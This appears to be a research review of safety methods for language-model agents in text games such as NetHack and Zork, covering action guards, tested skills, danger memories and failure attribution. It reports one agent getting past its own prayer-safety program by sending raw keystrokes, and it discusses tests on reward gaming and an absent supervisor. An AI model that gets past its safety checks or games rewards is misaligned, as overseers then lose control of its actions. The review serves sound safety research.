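A guard needs a high catch rate in a long game. An agent that issues a fatal command on 2% of its turns dies in 64% of 50-turn episodes. If a guard catches 90% of these commands and the replacements are safe, the figure falls to 9.5%. Getting it below 5% takes a catch rate of about 95%. These estimates assume that the guard's mistakes are independent of the model's, which may not hold if the guard is a second call to the same model with the same map, because it may well miscount the same column.

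### Replacing keystrokes with tested actions

A designer can restrict the agent to larger actions that have already been tested, instead of checking each command. Cupiał and colleagues wrote 78 such actions, called skills, for NetHack. Each skill, such as "explore" or "fight_melee", is a Python procedure that issues the keystrokes itself. The model picks a skill, and the code runs until it finishes, gets stuck or is stopped by a panic handler, a check that runs after every keystroke. One handler stops the skill if the character loses health, and another stops it if a new enemy comes within reach. The code also records observed traps and plans routes around them.

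This spares the model several tasks it does badly, such as counting squares and remembering where a trap was. But the panic handler for lost health reacts only after the damage, so it can't help against anything that kills in one blow.

The comparison kept the game, the observations and the model the same and changed only the actions on offer. Each version of GPT-5 played 32 games of NetHack:

| GPT-5 in NetHack | Single keystrokes | Skills only |
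|---|---|---|
| Average progress | 1.78% | 4.64% |
| Average deepest dungeon level | 1.50 | 5.73 |
| Games reaching level 4 | 3% | 84% |
| Cost per game | $50.41 | $6.44 |

Over 14 models, average progress rose from 0.69% to 1.98%.

These results show that the agent got deeper into the game, but they don't show that it played more safely, because BALROG's progress measure ignores whether the character is alive. Cupiał and colleagues report no death rates for NetHack. An episode could end in death, after 5,000 steps, or after 150 steps without progress. An agent that wanders around the first level until time runs out survives, while one that reaches level 6 meets much stronger monsters. The skills may well have raised the death rate per game, even if they lowered it for any given level.

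The MiniHack results are more relevant to this question because the character must survive to reach the staircase. In one level, the agent must find a wand of death and use it on a minotaur. GPT-5 succeeded in 97% of attempts with skills and 28% with keystrokes. Agents can also fail by running out of time, and the results don't include a count of deaths, so the death rate could be anywhere from 0 to 3% with skills and from 0 to 72% with keystrokes.

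The skill library is also incomplete. In one game where GPT-5 could use both skills and keystrokes, a vault guard told it to drop its gold, and no skill did that. GPT-5 opened some unrelated menus, tried "explore" to no effect, and then dropped all 650 gold pieces with keystrokes. In another game, the ranged-combat skill did nothing, so GPT-5 used keystrokes to throw a javelin and killed a gas spore, a monster that explodes when it dies. An agent restricted to skills could have done neither. Across the 14 models, agents with both skills and keystrokes made 95% as much progress as agents with skills alone, at 2.3 times the cost. Allowing keystrokes also lets an agent take actions that nobody has tested in advance.

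Testing a skill does not ensure that an agent will use it safely. For example, the library includes a skill for eating a corpse off the floor, which an agent can call at the wrong time.

### Safe steps and unsafe plans

All three methods examine one action at a time. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that judges single actions well also produces safe plans. The tasks are household chores in a text simulator, and the model receives the complete state of the house as structured text.

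The first test gives the model one action and the state of the house, and the model classifies the action as safe or unsafe. The test has 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples, covering 41 causes of harm, such as wiping a hot stove burner. In the second test, the model writes a complete plan for one of 243 tasks. The plans average about 22 steps, and each house contains about 12 potential hazards. The simulator carries out the plan, checking for a hazard before each action and at the end.

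One task is to microwave a plate with a slice of potato. The microwave already contains a metal spoon, one plate is metal, another is dirty, and one potato has expired. Afterwards, the microwave has to be off and the fridge closed. Every task has at least one safe solution.

The table gives results for five of the nine models. When planning, each model had safety guidelines and examples of safe plans, and it reviewed its own plan before the simulator ran it.

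| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Safe actions recognised | Plans that reached the goal | Plans without a hazard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 77.3% | 90.1% | 84.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 84.0% | 60.9% | 70.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 93.4% | 51.2% | 50.8% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.6% | 59.6% | 21.9% | 59.1% | 15.3% |

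Qwen3-32B was the most accurate judge of single actions, but only about half its plans were free of hazards. (The text of the paper gives this figure as 51.65%, which is another model's result in its table.)

Part of the gap arises because errors accumulate. If its errors are independent, a judge that recognises 91.8% of unsafe actions has only a 36% chance of catching 12 in a row. This exaggerates the problem, since a plan may not involve every hazard, but it shows why a good score on single actions isn't enough. In the first test, the judge is also shown an action and asked about it, whereas a planner has to check each step without being prompted and keep track of how its earlier steps have changed the house.

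After noticing a hazard, an agent must also plan how to deal with it. After self-review, plans left 57% of the hazards they encountered unaddressed. They included a corrective step, such as washing the plate, for 32% and used a safer object for 11%.

I think the most important reason is that some hazards come from leaving out an action. A guard that checks each command can't catch an agent that forgets to turn off the stove, because there is no command to block. Of the 12 potential hazards in an average house, about 7 arise after the task is complete, and these accounted for 62% of Gemini 3 Pro's unsafe plans. In *Zork*, dropping the lantern in a lit room is harmless, and so is walking towards the cellar, but doing both without picking the lantern up again is dangerous. A guard for that game should therefore check the character's condition at certain points, for example that it is carrying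 a lit lantern before it goes down the stairs.

Caution can make an agent less useful. Used as a guard, Gemini 3 Pro would miss fewer than 1% of unsafe actions but block nearly a quarter of safe ones, at least on examples like these. Self-review raised the share of GPT-5-mini's plans without a hazard from 60.9% to 70.0%, but it lowered the share that reached the goal from 79.8% to 60.9%, and fewer plans both avoided hazards and reached the goal.

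The share of plans without a hazard is misleading by itself. Qwen3-4B scores higher on it than Qwen3-32B because a plan that fails early has fewer chances to cause harm.

Farag and colleagues also let models plan one step at a time and saw no significant improvement, which they attributed to the model being able to see everything from the start. In a cave or a dungeon, the first warning, such as a breeze, may come after the plan is made, and an agent that doesn't revise the plan will keep going despite it.

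## Recording dangers in memory

An agent can revise its plan in response to a warning only if the warning is still in the prompt when the model chooses its next action. A warning from the previous episode will be missing unless the harness carried it over. A danger memory stores information about hazards that the agent can consult before acting. Its designer has to decide what to record, when to record it and what triggers its retrieval.

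*Reflexion* (2023) introduced a simple version that many later systems copied. After each attempt, the agent writes a short summary of the result, which may be only success or failure, and the harness adds the summary to the prompt for the next attempt. On ALFWorld's household chores, Reflexion agents did 22 percentage points better than strong baselines after 12 rounds of learning. But ALFWorld has no dead ends, so this result is not evidence that written lessons prevent fatal mistakes.

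Designers have since stored dangers in at least five forms:

| Form | What it costs | What it loses | Hazards it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | Model calls to search it, and some skill at programming | Nothing the agent saw, but nothing marks an entry as dangerous | Slow ones, such as a draining lantern, whose cause shows only in hindsight |
| Lesson written after a death | One model call per death | Most of the detail, and its whole value if the model misread the death | A rule such as darkness |
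| Mark on a map | A few characters per place | The reason for the danger, and often the time of the sighting | A fixed pit; a moving monster only if the mark has a time |
| General rule | Several cases, or knowledge from outside the game | Exceptions | A rule such as darkness, including in places the agent has never seen |
| Executable code | Writing and testing | Anything the code can't read from the game's output | Visible dangers with an exact test, such as lava or a monster in the next square |

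### Keeping everything

The harness in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appends every observation, action and outcome to a text file, so the agent does not have to choose what to record. The agent searches the file with ordinary programming tools and could, for example, list every turn on which its health fell. A summary is easier to search, but it may leave out a detail whose importance becomes clear only much later.

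In the NetHack test, each agent played five episodes in a row from the same random seed, and the log carried over after each death. With GPT-5.6, the best of the five episodes averaged 24.5% on BALROG's progress measure with the log and 13.5% without it. With the open-weight model Kimi K3, the averages were 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it. The log made only a modest difference in the first episode, when the agent had no earlier lives to look up.

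These figures show that the log helped the agents get further, but not that it kept them alive. A best-of-five score can't fall when an agent dies more often, and Fox and colleagues did not count deaths. The runs also started from the same seed, so at least part of the dungeon repeated, and an agent could benefit from looking up where the stairs were as well as what had killed it. Both versions already had some protection, since their instructions warned about rotten corpses and the staircase that ends the game, and the harness interrupted a batch of actions whenever the character took damage or a new monster appeared.

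A log is of little use to an agent that can't search it well. Fox and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with undisclosed rules. An agent that could only read the log scored 23.1%, about the same as an agent with the full set of tools and no log (24.0%). Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, and adding Python raised it to 38.3%. The logs could reach 320,000 lines, far more than a model can read on every turn.

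The agent also has to suspect there is something to find before it will search. If it sees no danger in a trap door, it has no reason to look up what happened the last time it went through one.

### A lesson after each death

In *Learning to Play Like Humans*, Zhang and Long (2025) built an agent that writes down lessons as it plays, and tested it on nine hand-written games, including *Zork I*. Whenever the score changes, a model reads the recent turns and summarises where the character was, what it did and what is worth remembering. *Zork I* deducts points for a death, so a death also triggers a summary, to which the model adds a suggestion for next time. The harness stores each summary in a vector database with up to four tags, one of them the room. On later turns, it searches the database for the summaries closest in meaning to the current situation and adds them to the agent's prompt.

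In one example, the character died in the dark, and the agent noted that it might need a light. It hadn't found one yet, so it could only suggest looking. Several attempts later, it found the lantern in the living room. When it next went into the dark, the prompt contained the advice to turn on the light first.

With the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B, the complete system averaged 39.7 points in *Zork I* over the last three of ten plays, compared with 27.8 without the summaries. But the summaries also cover successes, such as finding an egg worth five points in a tree, which the agent then collected at the start of later plays. The 12-point gain therefore mixes avoiding deaths with remembering where the points are, and Zhang and Long did not report how often the character died. The summaries didn't help an agent with only a map, which averaged 11.0 points with or without them.

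A harness that writes to memory only when the score changes misses many dangers. An agent may lose its lantern or barely escape the thief without any change in score, and the harness then records nothing. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026), which is about physical machines, recommends giving priority to near misses and successful recoveries as well as failures. The same policy would suit a text game, where an agent that survives a near miss can learn much of what it would have learned by dying.

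Some of the lessons may also be guesses. In an example from Zhang and Long's prompt, the character dies in one room after ignoring a rabbit in another, and the suggested lesson is to check the rabbit first next time. Nothing connects the rabbit to the death, but once this advice is stored, it looks the same as advice that has worked.

Shi, Fang and Chen (2025), in *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents*, used lessons inside a tree search, a method that plays out many simulated continuations before each real move. At each point in a simulation, the program picks the command c with the highest value of

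Q(s, c) + w × P(c) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, c))

Q(s, c) is the average reward so far from using command c in position s, and w is a constant, set to 50 for *Zork I*. N(s) is the number of simulations that reached s, and N(s, c) is the number that tried c there. P(c) is the probability that GPT-3.5 outputs c given the latest text and the stored lessons. When a simulation ends in failure, GPT-3.5 writes one sentence explaining why and what to do instead. Up to three of these lessons go into the prompt for further simulations from the same starting position and change P(c).

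Shi and colleagues illustrate this with *Zork*'s living room, where opening the trap door leads to a quick reward and then to death. Without lessons, the search assigned values of 13.02 to opening the trap door and 12.66 to taking the lantern, so the agent opened the trap door. With a lesson about having a light source before entering dark areas, the values were 4.41 and 14.26, and the search tried taking the lantern in 252 of 350 simulations.

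Over three runs of *Zork I*, the lessons raised the average score from 38.33 to 48.66. Most of the score came from the search. When GPT-3.5 played directly, it scored 0 without lessons and 5 with them, and the lessons made no difference in seven of the nine games tested. A stronger model might use them better.

The search also needs many simulated deaths. It runs 50 simulations for every available command, or about 800 before a typical move in *Zork I*. An agent with one life can't search this way unless it has an accurate simulator of the game.

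### Marks, rules and checks

Marking a danger on a map takes much less text than writing a lesson about it, but the mark can go out of date. In *AUTOMEM* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B could search and edit a folder of text files during play. Claude Opus 4.6 read transcripts of whole episodes and rewrote the agent's prompts, file layout and code. The system kept a revision only if the average score improved.

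In NetHack, the original agent added a line to its map file whenever it noted something, and thousands of duplicate entries buried the useful ones. The revised version keeps one entry per map coordinate and overwrites it with each new sighting. This and other changes cut the memory's growth from 138 characters per step to 6.

Overwriting works well for a pit, which stays in place, but less well for a monster. If the agent sees a troll in one square and later in another, the map contains two trolls until the agent looks at the first square again. A better method would be to keep one entry per monster, with the turn it was last seen, and trust older entries less. Overwriting can also erase a danger, for example if a dropped object covers a trap and the new entry mentions only the object.

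Opus 4.6 also stored dangers as rules and code. The NetHack agent started with a file of safety rules, and its game rules covered unsafe corpses. Code steered the agent around lava in MiniHack and blocked it from sleeping next to a monster in Crafter, a survival game. The agent's own notes reset every episode, but these rules and checks carry over because they are part of the harness.

A check in code runs on every turn, whether or not the model's reasoning accounts for the danger, but it must read the game's output correctly to work. The revision that added the lava check also had to fix the code that read the map, because the same symbol can mean different things in different MiniHack tasks.

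The revisions raised average progress in NetHack from 0.42% to 1.57%, and training a copy of the model to manage the files raised it to 1.85%. Each average comes from five episodes, and the system kept revisions based on their scores on the same fixed seeds, so the gains may be smaller in new dungeons. It is also unclear how much the danger records contributed, because another revision added an instruction to go downstairs whenever the agent was next to a staircase, which raises the progress score directly. In the one series of episodes that Wu and colleagues describe, the original agent died within a few hundred steps and the revised one survived for thousands.

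Opus 4.6 could draw on its existing knowledge of NetHack, whereas Zhao, Du and An (2026), in *Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences*, built rules from recorded accidents. Their workshop paper is about robots, not games, and they call the experiments preliminary. Each record contains the command (such as "push vase"), the scene, the harm (such as breakage) and the time. The system combines similar records into rules with a pattern, a response and a confidence score. One rule blocks pushing anything fragile, with a confidence of 0.92. When a new command matches a stored case or rule closely enough, the system blocks it and asks the planner for another. After the system blocked "push glass vase", the planner proposed going around the vase.

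Over 200 interactions, the system condensed 78 records into 12 rules. Zhao and colleagues compared it with other planners in 50 scenarios:

| Planner | Safe | Task completed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 52% | 98% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 78% | 89% | 11% |
| Learned records and rules | 94% | 97% | 3% |

The learned rules seem to have been safer and less over-cautious than the fixed ones. But the result depends on how good the fixed rules were, and with 50 scenarios, the 16-point difference in safety amounts to about eight cases. The robot can also identify which action caused harm more easily than an agent in a text game can, because a vase breaks as soon as the robot pushes it.

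### Finding the fatal decision

In a text game, the last command before a death is often the wrong one to blame. Suppose the character goes down *Zork*'s trap door without a lantern, walks south in the dark and dies. The agent could draw at least three lessons from this:

- Going south from the cellar is fatal. In the next episode, the character goes north instead, still in the dark, and probably dies there.
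- Going down the trap door is fatal. The character avoids the cellar from then on and gives up most of the game's points.
- Going down without a light is fatal. The character takes the lantern, lights it and explores the cellar.

Researchers call the general problem failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the step to look for as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. *DeFA* (2026) uses a more practical test, in which a language model judges whether a correct alternative was available at each suspect step and whether taking it would have turned failure into success.

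Walking south fails this test, because every other way out of the cellar is dark or barred. Going down passes, because the agent could have taken the lantern first, and some earlier commands in the living room pass for the same reason. The last of these commands is the most useful one to record in a danger memory, because a warning there comes closest to the danger while the agent can still avoid it.

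Language models have not been reliable at finding the decisive step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on a benchmark of logs from failed tasks in which several agents worked together. The model located the step more accurately when it read the log one step at a time than when it read the whole log at once. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, calls even frontier models' accuracy on this benchmark "miserable". This may be out of date for the newest models, but *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) warns that language-model judges can be unreliable on long histories.

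The survey also describes AgentRx, a method that makes the judge's task easier. A model writes conditions that a correct run should meet, then checks every step against them, and a judge sees the resulting list. In *Zork*, one condition could be that the character has a lit lamp whenever it enters a dark room. The character first breaks this condition by going down the trap door.

In a game, the harness can also test alternatives to a suspect command. After an episode in Jericho, it can reload the position just before the command, have a player try something else and check whether the character survives. Once a death becomes unavoidable, it stays unavoidable for the rest of that play, so the harness can use binary search to find the command that made it so. This takes about nine positions for a death on turn 400. Each position needs several attempts, and the player may miss an escape that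 exists. These replays amount to extra lives, so anyone who lets the agent learn from them should report them.

Sometimes the mistake is a failure to write something down. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails to record a map coordinate at step 50 and gets lost at step 800. Searching only the commands would not reveal this, so the log should also include changes to the agent's memory.

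### A record for one danger

The six-field record below is this report's own synthesis of these designs, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The table shows it for *Zork*'s cellar after the first death, and again after an episode in which the character went down with a lit lantern.

| Field | After the first death | After a safe visit with the lantern |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | The next command leads to a dark room, and the character has no lit lamp | The same |
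| Action | "Down" through the trap door in the living room | The same |
| Consequence | The door shuts, and a grue kills the character when it walks on in the dark | The same |
| Place or scope | The cellar; possibly every dark room | The same |
| Number of observations | 1 death in 1 visit without a light | 1 death in 1 visit without a light; no deaths in 1 visit with one |
| Remedy | Find a light source (untested) | Take the lantern and turn it on before going down (worked once) |

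The harness should compare the record of a danger with the command the model proposes and the room it leads to, because other cues can come too late or fail to match. The agent sees the game's sentence about the pitch-black room only after the trap door has shut. A search by place would probably also find the record too late, since Zhang and Long prompt the model for the location before death, and a summary of this death would likely be tagged with the cellar. A search by similar wording may fail because the description of a lit living room has little in common with a note about darkness.

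The count of observations shows how much evidence there is. *LiSA* (2026), which is about safety filters for language-model agents, warns that reusing a poorly supported memory is much riskier in safety work than in ordinary tasks, because a single wrongly retrieved item can let an unsafe action through. The count should include safe visits as well as deaths. A crude estimate of the risk after k deaths in n visits is

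(k + 1) / (n + 2)

which assumes that every level of risk was equally likely beforehand. One death in one visit gives 67%, while one death in twenty visits gives 9%. A note that says only "died here" can't distinguish the two.

With this formula, a single death can also make an agent over-cautious. After one death in one visit, the character would need 37 further visits without dying to bring the estimate down to 5%, and a guard with a 5% limit would never allow them. Counting visits with a light separately from visits without one avoids this, because a death in the dark no longer counts against a character that carries a lit lantern. One safe visit with the lantern isn't enough to show that the risk is low, so the guard would still need other evidence, such as the game's text about grues.

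On the next visit, retrieval should work as follows:

1. The character is in the living room with the trap door open. The lantern is still on the trophy case, and the model proposes "down".
2. The harness looks up "down" on the map from the previous episode and finds that it leads to the cellar, which is dark. The inventory shows no lit lamp.
3. The cue matches, so the harness holds the command back and adds the record to the prompt, including the remedy.
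4. The model takes the lantern and turns it on. Neither command matches the cue.
5. The model proposes "down" again. The character now has a lit lamp, so the cue doesn't match and this record no longer blocks the command.

The scope of a recorded danger determines where else it applies. When the character is about to climb to the dark attic without a light, the record of a death in the cellar applies only if the danger extends to every dark room, which one death doesn't prove. A warning is enough for the attic, because the character can go back down to the kitchen. If the agent doesn't yet know whether an unexplored room is dark, the harness can only suggest carrying a lamp.

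*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* proposes also storing the time of an experience, where the information came from and what assumptions it rests on. These details add little to a record of the cellar, but the time is essential for the thief because he moves around.

When an episode starts with a new layout, the harness should delete or disable every record that applies only to a particular place, since the pits may be in different rooms. Records about rules, such as the danger of walking in the dark, can stay unless the designer has changed the rules.

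## Checking whether remembered dangers prevent later deaths

A designer can test whether a danger memory works by comparing the same model's death rates with and without it. Both versions should play on the layout where the agent collected its records and on new layouts where the rules are the same but the pits have moved, since only the remembered rules will still apply there.

Suppose the character dies in 40% of episodes without the memory, on both the old layout and new ones. With the memory, it dies in 10% of episodes on the old layout and 30% on new ones. The memory therefore cuts the death rate by 30 points on the old layout and 10 points on new ones. The 10 points probably come from rules that apply across layouts, and the other 20 points on the old layout come from knowing the map. A memory can also lower the death rate by making the agent too cautious to leave the first room, so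 the comparison has to include how far the agent gets.

Several studies from 2026 come close to this design, but they mostly measure scores.

### Playing the same dungeon again

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 text games with unfamiliar or counterintuitive rules that an agent has to learn by playing. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work doesn't. Ten games repeat the same situation in every episode. The other ten change the layout, characters or objects between episodes but keep the same rules.

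Dungeon is the game most like *Zork*'s cellar. It has 20 rooms, some with traps or monsters, and a torch that burns down with every move. A key in one room opens another that holds 25 gold. The final score is the gold the character holds plus 10 points for escaping through the exit. The best possible score is 54, which Li and colleagues rescale to 100. A character that dies or runs out of light loses the 10 points but apparently keeps its gold. If so, a character that died just before the exit with 44 gold would still score 81 out of 100. The results include scores but no count of deaths.

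Each agent played three series of five consecutive episodes in the same dungeon, starting each series from scratch. In the simplest comparison, one version of the agent kept no memory between episodes, while the other had the full text of its earlier episodes in the prompt. "Best" in the table means the best of the five episodes, averaged over the three series.

| Model | Average, no memory | Average, full histories | Best, no memory | Best, full histories |
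|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.1 | 36.4 | 29.0 | 71.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 26.7 | 35.4 | 70.4 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 31.0 | 33.5 | 75.9 | 34.0 |

Memory helped Opus 5 a lot. Kimi K3's results varied too much between series to show a difference. When GPT-5 Mini had its histories, its best score was almost the same as its average, and it usually reached that score in the first episode. It seems to have repeated its first route and never found the better ones that the version without histories found by chance. This may be acceptable for safety, since repeating a route the character has survived is reasonable when nothing in the dungeon changes.

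Scores also rose during a series when the agent had no memory. For all three models, the last two episodes averaged 10 to 19 points more than the first two. The agent couldn't have learned from earlier episodes, so this rise was due to chance. Without a comparison group, researchers could easily mistake such a rise for learning.

The harness made a bigger difference than the memory. OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex are coding agents, which let the model write programs, run calculations and look up earlier feedback before it acts.

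| Model | Harness | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 84.3 | 96.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 83.7 | 98.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenCode | 82.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 72.6 | 92.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 71.1 | 87.0 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 71.0 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | OpenCode | 68.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 63.8 | 77.2 |
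| Qwen 3.8 Max | OpenCode | 60.9 | 92.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | OpenCode | 55.6 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | OpenCode | 52.2 | 78.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | OpenCode | 37.2 | 70.4 |

Opus 5 averaged 36.4 with the histories of its earlier episodes in a plain prompt and 94.1 in Claude Code. Harnesses like Claude Code also keep earlier episodes available, but Li and colleagues did not test them without that memory, so it is unclear how much of the 94.1 depends on it. The best student player averaged 67.8 and eventually reached 100.

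Li and colleagues also searched the records of play for eleven of the combinations in the table, leaving out Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, for evidence of what the agents had worked out. All eleven found the exit and the treasure in at least one series. None mapped the whole dungeon, and only Kimi K3 and Opus 5 (in both harnesses) identified every trap and monster and the damage each one does. Li and colleagues conclude that a successful route "does not imply discovery of the complete dungeon".

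An agent that has learned one safe route may be no safer than a beginner once it leaves that route. A designer could test this by locking a door on the route or starting the character in a different room, then counting deaths.

Dungeon's layout never changes, so the game can't show whether an agent learned anything that would help in another dungeon. Li and colleagues made a second version of each of the ten games that do change, keeping the situation the same in every episode, and compared how fast scores rose over ten episodes in the two versions. With its full histories, Opus 5 gained 3.76 points per episode when the situation repeated and 2.88 when it changed, about three quarters as fast. Without memory, its scores fell slightly in both versions.

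Testing only on repeated situations can lead to choosing the wrong model. In OpenCode, Claude Sonnet 5 learned faster than Opus 5 when the situation repeated (4.90 points per episode against 4.10) but more slowly when it changed (2.23 against 3.51). In one game, the agent has to please a series of bosses. Opus 5 had learned which objects on a boss's desk indicate what that boss likes, so it often chose correctly on the first try with new bosses. In the same episode, Sonnet 5 tested each boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67, while Opus 5 scored 137. If the bosses had been traps, Sonnet 5 would have had to set off each one to learn that it was dangerous.

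### Forty rounds of NetHack

NetHack builds a new dungeon for every game, so only rules and tools can carry over. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had six models each play it in rounds of ten games. After each round, the model read the records of its games and revised a library of notes, instructions and Python tools that it could use in the next round. Its weights never changed, and every game started with an empty conversation. The agents also had an expert guide to NetHack from the start. The experiment ran from round 0, before any revision, to round 40, for a total of 2,460 games.

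| Model | Average score, rounds 0–2 | Average score, rounds 36–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,019 | 5,831 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 1,500 | about 1,900 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 700 | about 730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 680 | about 800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 570 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 210 | about 120 |

Singh and colleagues found a statistically reliable rise only for Opus 5.5. Easier dungeons in the later rounds probably don't explain it, because all six models played the same ten games in each round and the others hardly improved. The amount of code doesn't explain it either, since in round 10 Opus 5 had three times as much tool code as Opus 5.5 but about a fifth of its average score.

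The rise was also uneven. Opus 5.5 jumped to an average of 9,015 in round 10, but three of the ten games supplied 69% of that round's total. From then on, its round averages ranged from 3,518 to 16,689. Each model went through the 40 rounds only once, so a second attempt might go differently. Singh and colleagues also note that they can't separate the value of the experience from that of the extra computation spent reviewing it. To test this, a comparison group could spend as much computation revising its notes without seeing any records of play.

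Opus 5.5 may well have become safer, because one of its rules was to gain experience by killing monsters before going deeper, unless it had a digging tool. It followed that rule in the three high-scoring games in round 10. But Singh and colleagues report score and depth, not death rates, and a character's score can rise even if it still dies in every game.

An agent can die from a danger it has already recorded correctly. In NetHack, praying heals a character only if it is in serious trouble and has not prayed recently. Opus 5.5 had written a control program that refused risky prayers. In round 1, when the character had 3 of its 18 hit points left, the agent bypassed the program by sending the prayer to the game as raw keystrokes, and the character died. The agent then added a rule to its notes to pray only through the program. In a game in round 10, with 8 of 94 hit points left, it waited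 until the program allowed a prayer, recovered fully and went on to score 25,822.

Even with the new rule, later agents in the same series sometimes bypassed the program and died while praying. The rule worked only when the model followed it. If the harness had run the prayer check on every keystroke, the agent couldn't have bypassed it.

### Thirty games without improvement

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested whether models improve at the opening section of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based wilderness game, when they play it 10 or 30 times in a row. The researchers gave each agent the rulebook and a card database, encouraged it to take notes, and asked it to maximise its score in the last fifth of the games. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 games and stayed far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an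 experienced player reached.

The game has a slow hazard called fatigue. Each point moves a card from the player's deck to a separate pile, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, a player choosing at random takes 3.5, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took 2.1. The models often pursued an objective without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that cause fatigue. They still did this after practice, although every game gave them new evidence of the harm.

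They also experimented little. Epoch AI counts 32 basic types of deck, and some models used the same type in every practice game.

These findings are compatible with the NetHack results. Opus 4.8 stayed roughly flat in NetHack too, and Epoch AI published its report in July, before Opus 5.5 existed. The main experiment also used a simple harness, although a few informal runs with code execution, Claude Code and Codex showed no significant gain. The expert's score comes from a single player.

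### Learning from one-bit warnings

An agent that dies at least knows that something went wrong. It gets no such signal when it breaks an unstated rule or pushes a box into a corner. Gallego tested whether a minimal warning is enough for an agent to work out the rule for itself. The method, called EPO-Safe, works in rounds:

1. The model reads a description of the grid and its current list of rules, then writes out a complete sequence of moves. It does this for three episodes.
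2. After each episode, it receives its visible reward and a list of the steps that were dangerous. The warning is one bit per step, so the agent learns that step 4 was dangerous but not why or by how much.
3. The model reviews the three episodes and rewrites its rules.
4. The next round starts with the new rules and no other memory.

The description never mentions safety or hidden penalties. Gallego ran three rounds on each of five grids with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, using three random seeds. One comparison group also rewrote its rules but saw only the visible reward. Another kept a fixed instruction to reach the target efficiently.

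The table gives the median hidden score in the last round, first for Sonnet and then for Gemini.

| Grid | Fixed instruction | Rules from reward alone | Rules from reward and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing | 38 / 35 | 35 / 35 | 43 / 43 |
| Whisky and Gold | −4 / −4 | 44 / 44 | 44 / 44 |
| Boat race | 20 / 20 | −10 / 12 | 20 / 20 |
| Absent supervisor | 17 / 17 | 17 / 41 | 25 / 41 |
| Off switch | 38 / 14 | 38 / 14 | 42 / 14 |

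In the box-pushing grid, both models typically found the safe detour when they had warnings. One resulting rule was that the box's cell is "directionally hazardous" and should not be entered from the north. Without warnings, the rules shifted toward discouraging the detour. One prohibited moving away from the goal, which the detour requires.

In Whisky and Gold, an item on the direct path gives 5 points but then makes 90% of the agent's moves random. The description mentions only an "item" worth 5 points. Agents with a fixed instruction took it every time, lost control and scored −4. Both groups that rewrote their rules learned to walk around it within one round, so the warnings made no difference. The danger in this grid also lowers the visible reward, so an agent can learn to avoid it from the reward alone. An agent should be able to learn to avoid deaths in *Zork I* the same way, because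 they deduct points, but not most dead ends.

The boat race is the clearest case of reflection making play less safe. Both models started by going round the track in the right direction, and agents with a fixed instruction kept doing so. Agents that reflected only on their visible reward began behaving worse, and Sonnet's median fell from 20 to −10. The same kind of reflection did little or no harm in the box grid and helped in Whisky and Gold, so the table supports a narrower claim than Gallego's conclusion that reflection on reward actively harms safety.

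(The text of the paper gives a hidden score of 41 for both models in the absent-supervisor grid, but its table gives Sonnet a median of 25.)

A single warning per episode that didn't identify the step led to the same final results, though sometimes one round later. This is encouraging for text games, where a death is also a single signal at the end of an episode. But a route through one of these grids takes about ten moves, while in *Zork* the mistake may come hundreds of commands before the death.

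Gallego also added false warnings to harmless steps, at rates from 5% to 50%, and told the model that warnings might be unreliable. At 50%, the hidden score fell by only 15% on average, but some of the failures were serious. In the box grid, the score fell from 43 to 35, the score for the unsafe route, once 10% of harmless steps produced a false warning. In the absent-supervisor grid, it fell from 41 to 17, the score for crossing the forbidden tile, at a rate of 20%. These scores suggest that the agents went back to the unsafe route in two of the five grids. Off switch and Whisky and Gold were unaffected at every rate. The boat race agents did badly at 5% and recovered at higher rates, which may be chance with so few seeds.

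Some agents handled the noise by labeling an action dangerous only if it drew a warning in at least two episodes. This rule is sensible in a grid where warnings are harmless, but in a game where the only warning is death, an agent must die twice from the same action before labeling it dangerous.

The experiment is also limited by its tiny grids and its three seeds, few enough that one unusual run can change the range of results. The source of the warnings is unrealistically good because it knows the hidden score, responds immediately and never misses a danger. Gallego reasonably argues that a person or monitor can often recognise a harmful step without being able to state the rule behind it, but real monitors miss some dangers. The noise test covers false alarms but not missed dangers, which matter more for safety.

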